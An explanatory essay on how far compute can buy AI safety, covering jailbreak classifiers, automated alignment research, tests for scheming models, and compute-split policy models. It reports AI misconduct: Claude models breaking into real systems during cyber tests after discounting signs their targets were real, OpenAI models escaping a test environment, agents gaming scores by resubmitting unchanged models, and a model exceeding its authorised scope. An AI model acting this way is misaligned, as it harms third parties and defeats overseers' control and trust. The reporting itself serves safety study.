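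Other evidence in the paper is also mixed. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made better choices than human researchers about how to proceed with AI research in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. Developers' own tests generally find models better than people at optimisation tasks that take people 8 to 40 hours, but poor at complex debugging. Informal experience suggests that AI systems working alone on an algorithm soon run out of easy improvements.

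Even a loop that passes the threshold could speed up progress in only some abilities. Improving an algorithm takes skills that a computer can test, such as making a training program run faster, and AI might get better at these without improving as much at others. The same company could then have a model that rewrites its training code in an afternoon and a medical assistant that improves only as fast as patients produce data.

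## What compute can and cannot buy in safety

Premise 4 is that safety work is cognitive work, so compute can produce it too. If AI improves fastest at work a computer can check, then how much compute helps safety depends largely on whether a computer can check safety work, which varies by activity. Running safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, takes chips for every conversation. Safety research takes chips for experiments, but also ideas and some way to tell whether they worked. Good judgment, such as noticing that a test machine is connected to the internet or holding back a model that isn't ready, may take hardly any chips.

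### Running safeguards

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI models that monitor conversations live and stop those that turn to subjects such as making chemical or biological weapons. A company can get this kind of safety by adding compute, and the amount needed per conversation is predictable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to run-time compute. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38%.

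The latest version of Constitutional Classifiers adds only about 1% to compute use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared it with three earlier designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and had testers search each for serious weaknesses.

| Design | Compute cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
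| Previous generation | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that sees both sides of a conversation | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, cheap then expensive | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Latest version | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The saving came from better design. The latest version checks every conversation by reusing numbers the guarded model has already computed, and passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. In an example based on an open model from Google, the first check takes about 377,000 FLOP per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model.

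The amount of compute a company uses for safeguards is therefore a poor guide to how well they protect. In the sample disclosure from the AI Futures Project, customers account for 19% of a company's compute. The first version of the classifiers would have used an extra 4.5% of that company's compute, and the latest would use about 0.2%. That is a cut of more than 95%, although the newer classifiers appear to protect at least as well.

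The evidence that the latest classifiers protect better than the previous generation is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the latest version, and 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up three or four on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also reports that refusals are 87% lower than with the original classifiers, but they fell by only about a third from the previous generation in the table.

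A developer can also use run-time compute to let a model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this as a defence against attacks at OpenAI, using two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that had not been trained against those attacks. Where the rules were clear, as in an arithmetic problem with one right answer, attackers' success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

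Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules at five settings of reasoning effort, without knowing which setting they faced. They needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest setting and about 23 at the highest. They needed about 16 at each of the three settings in between, so the model's resistance didn't rise steadily with compute.

Longer reasoning helped little where the rules were ambiguous. OpenAI used an AI system to look for ways to obtain harmful information, and the system succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning setting. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the scoring and the model's rules. Much of the information also has harmless uses, so a model could follow its rules and still be scored as failing. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time to think but still needs someone to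 write that law.

Later research added other conditions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but consistently makes them less robust if outsiders can see the intermediate steps. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), run-time compute adds more robustness to models that training has already made robust. If so, a developer that does too little safety training can't easily make up for it with more run-time compute.

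### Research with a score to aim at

Anthropic has also tested whether compute can be turned into safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an experiment on overseeing models stronger than their supervisors. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten alignment failures to fix. Alignment failures are ways a model's behaviour departs from what people want.

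The ten failures were deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, concealing uncertainty, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), reward hacking (gaming a measure of success), jailbreaks, and prompt injection (following an instruction hidden in the data the model reads).

Five agents worked in parallel on one failure at a time. Each agent read published research, proposed a training method and applied it to a small open model for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program scored the result and disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents shared their findings on a forum and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

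For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero, so the agents had little to gain from specialising in the easiest test.

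According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their leading method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues then collected ideas from 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

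Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt and could not improve their ideas after seeing a score. The agents tried about 150 methods and could learn from each one. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to get ahead.

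For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, while the agents' figure reflects the best methods they found. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would therefore have closed more than 60% of the gap.

The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost at most $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's work. Training all 1,601 methods the study produced would take about 800 chip-hours at half an hour each, plus the time to score the results.

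Here compute did produce safety results, but the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. Of their methods against sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. When Chen and colleagues left out the initial literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, although they ran this comparison only once. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference.

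People had also chosen the benchmarks, and that choice mattered more than any single idea. When the agents targeted only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. The agents also cheated in 39 of the 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues caught these cases with an AI monitor and excluded them.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best method scored 65% in simulated audits, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimizing for those audits, which covered only the ten failures, so the result is little evidence of how safe the model was otherwise. Chen and colleagues first titled their report *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.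 The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

### A goal that nobody can score

Suppose a developer instead asked the same agents to determine whether its next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), written by four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines a plan of this kind. Each generation of AI agents helps estimate the probability that the next is not scheming, and people gradually hand over more of the research to them.

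The agents would need a score to optimize. The most direct test would be to see whether the model causes harm when it has the chance, but nobody can run that test safely. Researchers must instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much they can infer about the new model from these results and combine them into one estimate. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task because it has no clear criteria for success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

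More compute lets a developer run more tests, but it doesn't reveal whether the tests share a weakness. Suppose each of ten tests would miss a scheming model one time in five. If the misses are independent, the model has about a one in ten million chance of passing all ten. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the model can tell a test from real use and would therefore pass every test. Then its chance of passing all ten is at least 5%, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would not bring it below 5%. A developer that assumed independence would be far too confident in its tests, even if it reported every result correctly.

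Extra compute can also make the outcome worse. Suppose one research proposal in a hundred has a flaw that reviewers can't see and that makes it look better than any sound proposal. A developer that generates ten proposals and picks the most convincing will choose a flawed one about 10% of the time. With 500 proposals, that rises to more than 99%. Bowkis and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure, which concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Chen and colleagues could guard against it with a hidden benchmark, but developers don't have that option when nobody knows how to write the benchmark.

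Human research has errors too. Bowkis and colleagues note that physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. That mistake could go uncorrected for a while without serious harm, but an over-optimistic safety assessment may lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. They could also use scalable oversight, which divides a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Both approaches need more research, and existing methods of scalable oversight have no good way to combine evidence that shares the same weaknesses. Compute would help with experiments on either approach, but nobody can say how much it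 would take to find an answer.

### Failures that were not shortages of compute

In 2026 Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Anthropic disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

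Anthropic lists checks that might have prevented this. Staff could have verified the internet connections beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or read the transcripts more thoroughly. They could also have told the models, in a sentence or two, which systems they were allowed to attack.

Anthropic already had the records it needed to find the three incidents, but it had not decided to look. The earliest incident dated from April, and the company only began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then went through 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents by the next day.

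The classifiers Anthropic puts on its released models could also have helped. Anthropic later tested the cyber classifiers from Claude Fable 5 on the three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. It had left such safeguards out of the original tests to measure what the underlying models could do. Measuring that is reasonable, but it is safe only on a properly isolated machine.

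Misconfiguration was only part of the explanation. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that their targets were real and had taken harmful actions to finish their tasks. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Nobody had written a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and offered no permitted solution.

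Anthropic has since built such a test. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Now that this rate can be measured, compute can help lower it further. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report that month citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had already used the compute to build and test the model. The tests could reveal the problem, but managers still had to decide to delay the release and its revenue. Further alignment training, which would take more compute, may yet fix the model.

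A few incidents at two companies can't show what limits safety work in general. When safeguards that use a lot of compute prevent an accident, there is usually nothing to disclose, so public cases probably overstate the share of safety problems that more compute can't solve. The incidents do show that a developer can have a great deal of compute and still lack a check it needs.

### If AI labour becomes cheap enough

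The strongest reply is that all of these missing inputs are cognitive work. A capable AI system could inspect every test machine before use, read every transcript, question a manager's reasoning and invent a benchmark that nobody has thought of. If premise 1 is right and computation can do all cognitive work, then enough compute could supply configuration, review and conceptual research.

Anthropic's response to the incidents supports this. After the first review, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years.

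Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal that by January 2027 the company's internal testing of its safeguards, probably with significant automation, will outperform the hundreds of outside participants in its bug bounty. The company also wants a system that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement, and AI that analyses records of all its critical development work for signs of trouble. It thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

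The reply assumes that AI becomes good at unscored work early enough. Premise 1 is about what computation can eventually do, but a safety planner needs AI to have this skill before the danger arrives. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days.

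It also assumes people can trust the labour they are buying. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, the first generation of agents must not be scheming, and each generation must then assess the next correctly. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that ten in a row were all correct would be only about 60%.

Reviewers and the systems they review may also share blind spots because their training is similar. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, and it would have missed the most serious of the three incidents because it accepted the model's mistaken account of where it was. Running more copies of that monitor would not have helped.

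Finally, somebody has to give the labour the right material to work on. Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering files for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Managers also still have to choose between goals. Anthropic moved a deadline for ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September 2026 to put the resources into more immediate improvements, which it expected to do more for safety.

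The reply could still turn out to be right. If AI systems become reliable at judging unscored work, and people can verify this, then premise 4 holds for nearly all safety work, apart from the willingness to act on the findings. But nobody yet knows how to score the task of establishing that reliability, so a developer can't simply assign it to the first batch of AI labour.

### Compute for researchers outside the large developers

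Outside researchers can already afford the kind of work that Chen and colleagues automated. The models in the main experiments had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, each method needed one chip for half an hour, and Anthropic has released the code. The larger runs, in which 12 agents spent a week on a model with 72 billion parameters, would cost about $8,000 for the agents at $4 an hour each, plus the chips. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened in 2025, also offers grants and cloud-computing credits.

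Compute credits do not give outside researchers access to a developer's unreleased models or records. Sonnet 5 could work on an early version of Opus 4.8 because the study took place inside Anthropic, partly through its fellowship programme. An outside group could not have repeated the experiment, even with ten times the chips.

METR instead got access to Anthropic's records by agreement. For its independent investigation of the four incidents, it can read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and interview employees, and Anthropic will let them share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.

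## Dividing compute between capability research, safety research and customers

If compute can be converted into safety work, a government could plan safety by setting a safety share, the fraction of its compute that a developer must give to safety research. The size of the share depends on which compute is counted. A developer that uses 50% of its chips for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers has a safety share of 5% of its total compute, but about 9% of its research compute. Pledges and proposals use both kinds of share, and some use shares of money instead.

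### Pledges and measured shares

In the best-known pledge, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to safety research over four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the company's compute as the company grew. If OpenAI's stock of chips doubled every year and a fifth of the 2023 stock was used for safety throughout, the safety share would be 1.25% after four years.

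OpenAI seems not to have delivered even the fixed amount. Jan Leike, who co-led the team that was to receive the compute, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get it. That month, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with it, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never provided the promised 20%.

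In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in the journal *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Budgets cover salaries and chips, so a third of the budget need not mean a third of the compute. But if compute takes 70% of a developer's R&D budget, assigning every employee to safety would use only 30% of the budget, so the developer would also have to give safety some compute to reach a third.

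In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented three things the company wants the public to be able to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. According to Mint, about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work's share of the compute for AI-driven R&D was about 12%.

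These figures depend on how staff classified each job, and Gan notes that the 6% comes from best-effort labels. Sources also name the category differently. Ghaffary describes the compute as going to "safety monitoring", which is narrower than safety research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not directly measure the company's effort on safety. This is plausible, since Anthropic's automated alignment study trained 1,601 methods in about 800 chip-hours.

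Anthropic's accounts help convert the 6% into a share of total compute. In October 2026 the company filed a Form S-1, the registration statement that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Gan calculates from this filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and then at least 73%, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan also reports Epoch AI's estimates that R&D accounted for about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and for about three quarters of OpenAI's in 2024 and about half in 2025.

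If R&D takes between 60% and 73% of Anthropic's compute, the 6% of R&D compute that goes to safety is between 3.6% and 4.4% of the total. The company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier, so safety's share would be $200 million to $245 million a quarter. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different periods and assumes that shares of spending match shares of compute.

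Other companies have not published comparable figures, so outsiders have looked for substitutes, such as publication counts. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 publications from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind by title. The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. A reader pointed out that the count missed a separate site where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work. Another objected that developers rarely publish the research that improves their best models, so the total amount of research is unknown. Finke himself doubts that his measure reveals much about what he wants to know.

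### Proposals to move compute

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter didn't specify what pacing would involve. The following month, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested requiring companies to use at least 70% of their total compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The 25% minimum for safety research is about six times Anthropic's share.

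The customer minimum accounts for much of the slowdown, and it lets companies keep earning revenue in the meantime. Raising it to 100% would amount to a pause on training. A company could get around the minimum by paying an outside firm to generate training data on the company's own chips and counting this as serving customers, or by training its next model on customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that the compute set aside for customers was used to serve them.

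The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies secretly spent it all on capability research. It would rise towards 25% once the rules seemed to be producing safety work. The AI Futures Project wants the government to pilot a minimum of 5% to 20% soon, but calls all of its proposals tentative, having spent less than a week on them.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy think tank, wants the government to define thresholds for severe risk from automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff from the risky research to serving customers, building applications, making AI safer or making society more resilient to it. IFP does not think the automation of AI research justifies these incentives yet, but it wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body,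 to write guidelines in advance. One would cover how to divide resources between capability research and safety techniques, though IFP does not propose percentages itself.

IFP also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute, though it opposes requiring this by law. Its examples of categories include pretraining, later training and commercial inference, but not safety research. A breakdown into those categories would show how much compute a company used to build models, but not what share went to safety.

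In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for government regulation and for the industry to support a broader slowdown. As Gan summarises it, the essay argues for using the extra time for safety research, rather than asking for a share of compute. President Donald Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports, while Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own.

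Time and compute are partial substitutes in safety research, because people can learn from deployed models, argue about results and fix their procedures without many extra chips. Whether a planner should ask for more months or more chips depends on how well one replaces the other and what must be given up to get each.

### A model of the split

Gan's preprint, in its November 2026 version, puts these choices into one model. A developer has a growing stock of compute K and divides it between capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), so that

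x + s + i = 1

The model covers the takeoff period, which Gan defines as the time from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outdoes top experts at nearly every mental task. At what he calls full speed, capability research gets 50% of compute, safety research gets 5% and customers get 45%, and takeoff lasts 18 months.

Capability grows at the rate

pace = φ × √(x × K)

where φ measures how productive research is with the current model. It rises tenfold over the period, because stronger models do research faster. The square root means that halving the research share cuts the pace to 71% of its former value. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve.

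The delay from halving the research share follows from adding up research effort. After t months at full speed, the accumulated effort is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. Finishing at month 18 therefore takes 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83 units. The quantity φ drops out because it depends only on the capability reached, so both paths need the same total effort. With half the research share, effort accumulates at 71% of the old rate, and the developer finishes when

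0.71 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83

This gives 2^(t/12) = 3.59 and t = 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens the delay because the slower developer does its later research with more chips.

The table applies the same formula to other shares, including the 5% that the AI Futures Project's minimums would leave.

| Share for capability research | Months to finish, compute doubling every six months | Months to finish, compute fixed |
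|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 | 18 |
| 25% | 22 | 25 |
| 10% | 28 | 40 |
| 5% | 33 | 57 |

The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25% of compute it would give to safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% spent on capability research, which corresponds to the 10% row. The proposal would then delay the end of takeoff by about ten months under Gan's formula, or by fifteen if safety research did not also advance capability. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so this difference could determine whether the US can carry out the plan without losing its lead.

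Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

σ × (½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%))

Here σ is the amount learned in a month at the original 5% share, which Gan sets at 0.086. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% makes the bracket ½ + ½ × 1.41, or 1.21, so learning speeds up by about a fifth.

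This formula also shows why extra time is valuable. For a developer to learn in one year what would take two years at a 5% share, the bracket must equal 2. That means √(s ÷ 5%) must equal 3, so the safety share must be 45%. A developer unwilling to give up that much compute would need the second year, but an extra year adds its own danger, which the next formula includes.

The hazard is the chance per month of permanently losing control of AI, given that this has not happened yet:

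hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace) × e^(−S)

State risk accumulates with every month spent at a dangerous level of capability, because a model in use has repeated chances to do harm. Step risk comes from each advance in capability, however quickly it happens. Knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion. At the 5% share it halves the hazard about every eight months, and at 10% about every seven. Slowing down gives knowledge more time to build up before each advance, but it also adds months of state risk.

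Adding the hazard over the takeoff period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan chooses the hazard so that this probability is 75% at full speed, which makes H about 1.39. He also runs a version that starts from 25%.

A regulator in the model tries to minimise H under two limits. No milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, to stay ahead of a rival. The other limit is a service budget, which caps how much customers may lose. The value of services grows with the square root of the compute that customers use and with the quality of the models. In the main case, the budget is 11.5% of what customers would have received during takeoff, or about two months of service. At a constant customer share i, the loss is

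1 − √(i ÷ 45%)

An 11.5% loss gives a customer share of i = 45% × 0.885², or about 35%. If capability research keeps its 50%, nearly 15% of compute is left for safety research.

### Who should give up the compute

Every extra chip for safety research must come from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, they lose services, but each capability advance arrives on schedule. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their chips but wait longer for better AI and for the end of takeoff, when capability research in the model stops and frees its compute.

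At the allocation just described, moving a percentage point of compute from capability research to safety reduces H by 25% more than moving a point from customers. Customers still lose from the delay in completion, and how much they lose depends on how much of the freed compute they could use. If they could use all of it, their share would rise from 35.2% to 95% on completion. The value of their services would then rise by 64%, because √(95 ÷ 35.2) is 1.64, so they would lose a lot with each month of delay. If they could use only their original 45%, the value would rise by 13%.

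Gan finds that taking compute from either source causes the same loss when the jump is 34%, which corresponds to a customer share of 63.5% after takeoff. If customers could use more than that, the compute for extra safety research should come from their share. If they could use less, some should also come from capability research. Gan sees evidence for both cases in Anthropic's S-1. The company describes its compute as a single pool that it can move between uses and says demand has historically exceeded capacity, but it also warns that it may be left with leased equipment poorly suited to its needs.

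A few plausible changes to the inputs reverse the answer, as the next table shows. There, "responsiveness" means the power to which research compute is raised in the formula for pace, which is 0.5 in the main case.

| Input changed | Threshold | Cheaper source of safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Customers, if they could use more than 63.5% afterwards |
| Research share 65% instead of 50% | 97.4% | Capability research, whatever customers could use |
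| Research share 35% | 46.6% | Customers, even if they could use none of the freed compute |
| Responsiveness 0.3 | 98.2% | Capability research, whatever customers could use |
| Responsiveness 1 | 41.1% | Customers, even if they could use none of the freed compute |
| Customers value extra compute less steeply (power 0.25) | 239.9% | Capability research, whatever customers could use |
| Customers value extra compute more steeply (power 0.75) | 42.9% | Customers, even if they could use none of the freed compute |

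Taking a percentage point of total compute from capability research causes little delay when its share is already large or when its progress depends only weakly on compute. The faster the value of extra compute falls as customers get more of it, the more it hurts to take chips from customers who are already short of them.

Extra safety compute should come from capability research only if that research uses more than 64% of a lab's compute. Estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic range from about half to three quarters, so the evidence doesn't settle the question. Gan concludes from Anthropic's 2026 accounts that the extra compute should come from slowing capability work. But the 73% share Gan uses also includes free users and internal use, and Gan accepts that the true research share could be below 64%.

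Responsiveness is just as uncertain. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* used an exponent of 0.2 on compute for AI research as a whole. If that applied to a single developer during takeoff, the developer would lose less by taking compute from capability research than from customers. A developer whose progress depended almost entirely on chips would have an exponent near 1 and should take the compute from customers instead. Short-run estimates of how customers respond to token prices favour taking compute from capability research, although customers may respond differently in the long run.

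The size of the sacrifice also matters, because each further chip customers give up is a greater loss to them. So in Gan's main calibration, a large enough budget always takes some compute from capability research too. This happens at a budget of 30.2% even if customers could use all the freed compute. A government could therefore take the compute for a small increase in safety research from customers alone, but a large increase would require slowing capability research.

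### Early or late

In the main case, when safety research gets its compute matters more than where that compute comes from. Giving safety research a constant 14.8% of compute, taken from customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. A schedule that takes as much from customers but gives safety research more of its compute early lowers the probability to 51%. The schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and returns to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Allowing the schedule to take compute from capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point.

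In the model, customers lose less when they give up a given share of compute to safety work early, because there are fewer chips and the AI models are weaker. Early safety work also protects against nearly all the danger, since most of it comes later. Starting from 25% instead of 75%, the same schedule lowers the probability to 14%. The schedule cuts H roughly in half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 when the starting probability is 75% and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it is 25%.

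The AI Futures Project reaches nearly the opposite view about when to slow down. It objects to its own fixed minimums because most of the delay they create comes while capability is low. It would rather have the extra time late, when the danger is greatest and stronger AI systems could help with alignment and governance. In Gan's model, by contrast, cuts to capability research come mostly at the start, because an early delay gives knowledge more time to accumulate before every later advance.

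The disagreement is about whether stronger AI makes safety research more productive. In his main case, Gan assumes that stronger models speed up capability research tenfold, but that a month of safety research teaches as much at the start of takeoff as at the end. He calculates that it remains better to put compute into safety early, relative to customers' compute, unless safety productivity more than triples during takeoff. If AI also sped up safety research tenfold, the answer could reverse.

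Because the danger comes late, the AI Futures Project thinks a ceiling on risk would be better than fixed shares of compute, if anyone could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of an AI takeover, and the government would hold it below a limit. In the group's example, a limit of 1% a month for each of three companies would allow a combined takeover risk of about 40% over 17 months, or about 60% over 30 months. A monthly limit therefore has to be stricter if pacing makes takeoff longer.

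### What the risk figures assume

Gan's percentages depend on assumed inputs, and he says they are not estimates of the real probability of catastrophe. He takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". The same example puts the risk at about 40% under a regime of risk assessments. Gan treats that figure as the risk under a different policy, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. He then chooses the value of σ, which sets the strength of safety research in the model, to reproduce it.

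The paper tests other strengths while keeping the underlying danger the same. In every row below, the regulator raises safety research's share of compute from 5% to 14.5%, taking the difference from customers, and keeps it there.

| Assumption about safety research or danger | Risk at a 5% safety share | Risk at a 14.5% safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75% | 58% |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 51% | 31% |
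| Half as productive | 94% | 88% |
| A quarter as productive | 98% | 97% |
| Danger continues after takeoff | 99.98% | 99.25% |

Tripling safety compute reduces risk by 20 percentage points in the second row and by about one in the fourth. A planner who knows safety's share of compute but not how productive the research is can therefore infer very little about how much it reduces risk. The difference between the rows also reflects how far compute can advance different kinds of safety work. If most of the remaining danger comes from failures nobody can score, the lower rows may be more accurate.

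The model has other limits. It represents competition only as a deadline, with no competitor that reacts, and the developer has no aims of its own. Total compute grows at a fixed rate whatever the rules, although a company facing a strict cap might build fewer data centres. The model measures services with an index rather than in revenue, so it can't show who would pay in money. Gan directed Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of it.

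### When developers compete

A developer that chooses how much of its compute goes to safety has to consider its rivals. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model several developers that buy compute and split it between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which improves a developer's chance of beating the others. They use the model to show how the split changes with the price of compute.

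When developers are similar, more expensive compute improves safety only if performance scales faster with compute than safety does. In that case, cheap chips let performance get ahead of safety, so a tax on chips would help. If safety scales faster, the same tax would make disaster more likely. Whether such a policy helps or harms therefore depends on how the exchange rate from compute to safety compares with the rate from compute to capability. Gan's main case uses a square root for both rates, although half of his safety learning needs no compute.

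A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely. Subsidising a developer that is much more cautious than its rivals usually improves safety, but subsidising one that is only slightly more cautious often reduces it. A government that gives cheap compute to the company with the best safety reputation would therefore need to know how much more cautious that company is than its rivals, which publication counts like Finke's can't establish. These results come from numerical solutions of an abstract game, so they indicate possible effects but don't measure them.

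A minimum share removes part of the problem because every company must give up the same fraction of its chips. Gan's regulator goes further and sets the whole split. Neither covers developers in other countries, so both proposals treat a rival's lead as a limit on how long the slowdown can last.

### Mislabelled work and spillover

All of these plans depend on someone being able to tell safety research from capability research. A developer under pressure has a reason to count capability work as safety research. Suppose a rule requires 14.8% of compute for safety, and a developer counts 5 points of capability work towards it. Capability research then gets 55% and safety 9.8%, while customers give up the same amount as under honest labelling. In Gan's formulas, safety learning runs 20% faster than at the original 5% share, instead of the intended 36%, and takeoff ends about two weeks sooner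 than it would have without the rule.

An auditor who counted every chip-hour correctly would still miss this, because the problem is in how the hours are labelled. Companies may not have accurate labels themselves. Gan quotes a statement in Anthropic's S-1 that the company plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

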